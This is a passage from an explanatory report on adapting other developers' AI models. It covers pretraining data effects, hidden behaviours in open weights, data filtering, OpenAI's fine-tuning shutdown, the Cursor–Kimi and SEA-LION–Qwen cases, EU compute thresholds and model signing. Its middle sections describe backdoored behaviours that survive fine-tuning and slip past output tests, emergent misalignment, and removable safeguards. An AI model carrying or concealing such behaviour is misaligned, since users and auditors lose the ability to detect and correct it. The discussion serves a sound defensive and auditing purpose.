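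The model pretrained with examples of bad behaviour started out worse than the model pretrained with ordinary text, but did better after post-training. If models simply returned to what pretraining taught them, as the elasticity argument suggests, the first model should have stayed worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Pretraining data can therefore have a lasting effect opposite to the one the text seems to encourage.

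The size of the effect is uncertain. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task, and each model was trained only once because a run took about 20,000 chip-hours. The researchers describe the loss of general ability as minimal, at two to four percentage points on average, but the model given good examples throughout pretraining lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the model on narrowly harmful data.

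Some downstream users could use this method. The researchers continued pretraining a finished base model for 1 billion tokens, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. At the speed and price of Olmo 3's midtraining, the extra pretraining would cost less than $100, excluding writing the documents and repeating the post-training. So when the training happens may matter more than who does it, but users need access to the base model to train at that point.

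### Hidden behaviour

A behaviour that someone hides in a model can survive a downstream user's fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, which gives more people a chance to add a hidden behaviour.

A user can't rule out a hidden behaviour by testing outputs, because a test covers only the prompts the user tries. Testing more prompts helps to find rare problems, but it won't reveal a behaviour that depends on a condition the tests never include.

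If the training data were available, an auditor could also search it for examples of the behaviour or for odd passages that recur too often. That search could still miss the cause, because a model can pick up a preference for owls from number sequences that contain no visible reference to them. Comparing a model's activations with those of an earlier version can reveal narrow training, but the user needs a version from before someone added the behaviour. If the behaviour entered during pretraining, there may be no such version. Checks on a model's origin can show whether somebody altered the file after release, but not what the developer put in it.

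For the archive, this is mainly a reason to limit what the model can do. A model that drafts replies for staff to approve can cause less harm than one that sends emails or edits the catalogue, whatever its weights contain.

### Protection and restriction

The case for durable safeguards is strongest where the harm is severe and the developer can't intervene after release. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. Durable safeguards also help well-meaning users. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own notes is unlikely to restore knowledge about biological weapons by accident, but it could easily weaken the model's refusals.

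But a safeguard in the weights applies to every user, so a vaccine laboratory faces the same gaps in the model's knowledge as a would-be attacker. Some subjects are also hard to divide, since many of the skills needed to defend a computer network are also needed to attack one. How much legitimate users lose depends on the method. TAR made the model worse at school maths, which has nothing to do with weapons. Filtering removed many harmless documents but left general scores almost unchanged, and a laboratory can put the missing papers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could also let trusted users search a database of the removed material.

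A developer could use the same techniques for other purposes, filtering out accounts of a massacre as easily as papers on viruses. Filtering works best on a precise set of facts found in few documents. If the developer of the archive's model had filtered out the border war, training on 3,000 staff replies probably wouldn't fill the gap. The archive could still supply its own documents through retrieval, and training on a billion tokens of newspapers might teach the model much of what was missing. A slant spread across thousands of ordinary articles would be harder to correct this way, because the archive couldn't identify a missing set of facts to supply.

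Users could judge such choices better if developers said what they had filtered, but full disclosure isn't always safe. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the documents they had removed, because releasing a ready-made collection of dangerous biology would defeat the purpose of filtering. The archive would need only a list of the filtered subjects, with test scores from before and after filtering, to know where it should rely on its own records.

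## Who can withdraw, restrict or replace the model underneath

A developer filters its pretraining data once, before release, but at any later time it can stop renting the model out, shut it down, or attach stricter terms to the next version. How much these decisions affect a user's changes depends less on how the user trained the model than on how they obtained it.

### Hosted, open-weight and fully open models

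Along with the weights, a few developers release the training code, the data or the means to rebuild it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Olmo 3 is one of these fully open models. Another is Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025 in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

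| | Fine-tuning service | Open weights | Fully open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can inspect the weights | The provider | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who can inspect the pretraining data | The provider | Usually only the developer | Anyone |
| Who can copy the model | The provider | Anyone | Anyone |
| What a user can retrain | Whatever the provider's methods allow | The published weights, by any method | Any published stage, or the whole model from the start |
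| Who can forbid a use | The provider, by closing the account | The developer, through the licence | The developer, through a licence that usually forbids little |
| Who can switch it off | The provider | Whoever holds the copy | Whoever holds the copy |

Governments can forbid a use under all three arrangements.

A provider that hosts a model can enforce its terms by refusing requests, but the developer of an open-weight model has to discover a breach of the licence and then take legal action. Licences differ in how much they restrict. According to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's latest models all use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Its permissions are irrevocable, so a developer can put stricter terms only on later versions. Meta's Llama has its own, more restrictive licence.

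No licence guarantees that a developer will release a successor. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first closed model. People who have Llama can keep using it, but they can't count on Meta to publish a better open model.

With a fully open model, the archive could also search the pretraining text to see how it describes the border war, and mix some of that text into its own training to limit forgetting. It could even delete the slanted articles and pretrain again, but few users can afford to. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the chips alone would cost about $2.8 million at the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed.

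### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

In April 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* presented fine-tuning as a growing part of the business. OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service on 7 May 2026, when it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

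Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models. In May, GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date, but on 14 October OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions and the models fine-tuned from them on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of that January can use the result for little more than a week.

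OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and doesn't explain the difference in its published schedule. The dates were unchanged as of mid-November 2026. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by negotiating dedicated capacity with its sales team.

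In an email to developers, OpenAI gave two reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning: newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and prompting is now "cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). OpenAI therefore sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning.

Some customers were unconvinced. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money was wasted, and noted that few models had been open to fine-tuning anyway. Another replied that customers could expect six months' notice, but they got half that. The thread also includes a complaint that OpenAI's newer models cost far more to use, and a guess that the company needs the chips for other things. A customer in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* thought the closure might save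 money but took away much of the appeal of OpenAI's services. These few posts don't show how many customers share the objections.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible for customers who wanted a format or a house style, because a model that follows a written description of a format well doesn't need training examples. It is less convincing for customers who wanted a behaviour to hold under pressure, since Maiya and colleagues found trained personas more stable than prompted ones.

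A customer can take a prompt to another provider the same day, but it can't take its fine-tuned model because it never had the weights. It can take its training examples and tests if it kept them. According to Sawers, Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini in May 2026, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude. A customer who moves to either has to train and test again, and the new provider can close its service too.

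### Is adaptation a form of dependence?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that publishing a model does little by itself to spread power over AI. They would see OpenAI's closure as a mild example of this wider problem.

According to one argument, adapting someone else's model is a form of dependence, however freely the user can change the weights. Building a large model takes computing power, data, labour to prepare the data, and software frameworks, and a few large companies control most of these. Publishing a model doesn't give users these resources, so the people who adapt it still can't make its successor. They also often run it on chips or cloud services from the same few companies. Those companies have power over them because they supply things that users need, can't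 make themselves, and can get from few others.

The claim about resources is hard to dispute, given what even Olmo 3 cost. The argument that needing a supplier puts a user in its power is weaker. It holds if the supplier can take the model away, or if the user will need a better one and can't get it elsewhere. Neither is necessarily true of someone with a copy on disk. The archive could answer enquiries with the same weights for ten years, as long as it keeps its catalogue up to date. A company that sells programming tools has to keep upgrading its model, because customers will compare it with current competitors. AI Central cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that in June 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

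Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from 24 July, makes the opposing case that open weights let organisations keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and run it wherever they like, without getting locked into one provider or losing what they have built. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) names Nvidia, Meta and Palantir among the early signatories. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they mostly offer closed models, and Anthropic had not signed.

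A developer cannot withdraw a model that is already on the user's disk. The signatories also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The archive can therefore keep using its copy if the developer changes its mind, but so can a person who has stripped out the model's safeguards.

The letter only partly answers Widder and his co-authors. Many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services and tools that users of open weights need, so they profit from the kind of dependence the *Nature* paper describes. The signatories also ask governments to expand access to computing power and invest in shared datasets, which would be unnecessary if weights alone made users independent.

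### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI programming tool, is one of the few firms that now train more than ever while most others work on prompts. In March 2026 it released a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the connection came out after Moonshot's staff examined Composer 2. A Cursor co-founder then said the company should have mentioned it from the start.

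Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how much the company changed Kimi, the model it built on. Cursor chose Kimi after testing candidate models for programming knowledge, expected speed and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. The company continued pretraining the model on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning that could change every weight. The reinforcement learning took place in copies of the environment that Cursor's customers use. The rewards covered correct code, coding style and communication, with penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When the model started to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, Cursor could add a reward to discourage it.

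| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The improvement is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, the improvement is 8.6 points using Cursor's measurement of Kimi's score and 0.7 points using Moonshot's. Some of the gain probably comes from fitting the model to Cursor's software, which Cursor wanted, but this makes the gain weaker evidence of better programming ability in general.

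Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much of the model's ability comes from Cursor's training, because the same training might have achieved much less on a weaker base. No one has published an experiment that would settle this by applying Cursor's training to several bases of different quality.

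Cursor had to accept Kimi's architecture, which has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. It also had to accept whatever Moonshot's pretraining had put into those weights, and it relied on a third company, Fireworks AI, to run the model during reinforcement learning.

The licence may have imposed a further condition. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes it as a modified MIT licence that requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The Indian Express reports that Cursor's revenue is over $2 billion a year, or about $170 million a month. But Cursor may have had separate terms. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said its access through Fireworks was part of an "authorized commercial partnership".

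Moonshot couldn't have taken the weights back in any case, and in May Cursor used the same checkpoint for Composer 2.5. The pressure to give up Kimi came from two committees of the US House of Representatives. In November 2026 they reported that Cursor would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The committees proposed banning Chinese-developed models from federal computer systems and contracts. It isn't clear whether the ban would cover a model that an American company had retrained as heavily as Composer 2. The committees also found that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, which supports the claim that users have few suppliers to choose from.

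Cursor was more exposed with the closed models it also offers from other companies, including OpenAI. After SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership, and it said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. A customer given such notice has to prepare to lose the models, even if the supplier later changes its mind. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, so they don't help a customer whose provider ends the service.

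In the long term, Cursor plans to stop adapting other developers' models. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceX, which owns one of the largest AI data centres. This fits the argument by Widder and his co-authors rather well, since Cursor could leave its upstream developer only by joining a company with the resources to be one.

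### SEA-LION and Qwen

AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapts models to the languages of Southeast Asia under the name SEA-LION. The work is part of a S$70 million government programme, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). *SEA-LION* (Ng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third generation of the models, which used Llama and Gemma as bases. A version of the fourth generation, from November 2025, uses Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

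AI Singapore added Alibaba's Qwen as a base for its SEA-LION models and kept other suppliers' models as alternatives. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists variants built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) is therefore only partly right to present this as a change of supplier.

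Qwen was an attractive base. TechNode reports that Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The SEA-LION version then received another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, a hundred times as much as the archive's newspapers might provide. AI Singapore supplied regional data and evaluated the model, and Alibaba provided technical support. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* describes further training on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs.

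Alibaba Cloud also announced in *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025) that the resulting model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights on a test of Southeast Asian languages. Both Alibaba Cloud and AI Singapore had an interest in a good score, so an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence. It is still reasonable to think that training on 100 billion tokens improved the model's ability in these languages, since smaller amounts of continued pretraining have helped elsewhere.

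AI Singapore kept Qwen's tokenizer and its context limit of 32,768 tokens. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the model card for a later version built on a newer Qwen base, states that this version also keeps the standard tokenizer. The tokenizer could make the models worse at Burmese or Khmer if it is poorly suited to those languages. The models' answers may also reflect a view inherited from Qwen on subjects where China and its neighbours disagree, such as the South China Sea, and a language test could easily miss that.

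SEA-LION is fairly independent because AI Singapore has its own regional data and its own way of testing the results. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen models, AI Singapore could keep the versions it has and train its next model on another base. It would have to pay for the training again and would still be limited to the bases that developers publish. The archive could do the same on a small scale by keeping its staff replies, corrections and test questions in a form that any model can use.

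### When a modifier becomes a provider

Changing a model can also make the user legally responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act gives the providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as writing technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify how much someone has to change a model to become the provider of a new one. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The EU's courts could interpret the Act differently from the Commission.

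A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. For an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, such as the smaller Apertus, that gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning every weight on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one 500,000th of the threshold. If the archive trained on a billion tokens of newspapers, it would still be at only one 5,000th of the threshold. The archive would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

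The modifier often doesn't know how much computation the developer used and can't estimate it. In that case, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, where 10²³ is the level at which it generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵. Training on the archive's 10 million tokens would take about one 70,000th of the computation needed to reach even the lower threshold.

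SEA-LION's 100 billion extra tokens are 0.28% of what Alibaba used for Qwen3-32B, or about 1/120 of the one-third threshold. If a quarter of Composer 2's computation went into the base, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, which is nine times the threshold. If Robinson's figure is right and Cursor offers the model in the EU, Cursor would count as a provider under this test. Its duties would cover only its own modification, not the original pretraining data, which Cursor has never seen and can't document.

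The test is easy to apply and spares small users a lot of paperwork, but it measures only the computation used to change a model and doesn't measure the change's effects. The insecure-code training that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned would fall far below a third of the original computation. A user below the threshold still has legal duties, because the Act has separate rules for people who build or use AI systems for particular purposes.

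### The holder's work, and checking a model's origin

A company that runs a model as a service also filters dangerous requests, watches for attacks and updates its defences. Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in a joint paper in October 2026 that anyone who downloads the weights has to do this work or go without those protections, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Both companies also signed the July letter in favour of open weights. They recommend controls that the holder can update quickly, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access and human oversight, because retraining a model can take too long when a new threat appears.

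Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise users to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can reveal whether someone has altered the file since its release. The developer computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file, and signs it with a private key. The user computes the hash of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature with the developer's public key. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so a match shows that the file is the one the developer signed. If there is no signature, they recommend recording the model's integrity as an open risk.

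Developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can run any program hidden in them as soon as someone opens them. Newer formats that store only the model's weights avoid this problem, though the weights can still contain a hidden behaviour.

A valid signature identifies who published a model file but not which model the publisher started from. A signed copy of Composer 2 would have shown that it came from Cursor, an American company, but not that it was built on a Moonshot model. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) argues that a publisher's country matters for jurisdiction and accountability but doesn't establish that a model is technically independent. It suggests that buyers ask for a model bill of materials, which lists what went into a model, and combine it with technical checks, since a supplier may leave something out. Cisco sells security products, but the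 Composer 2 case supports its argument.

The archive could check its own download in a few minutes. It should store the original weights, the signature and a copy of the licence on a disk that isn't connected to the server, because the developer may remove the download page. If a partner library offers an improved version of the model, the archive should ask which base model the library started from and what it trained on, as well as checking the library's signature.
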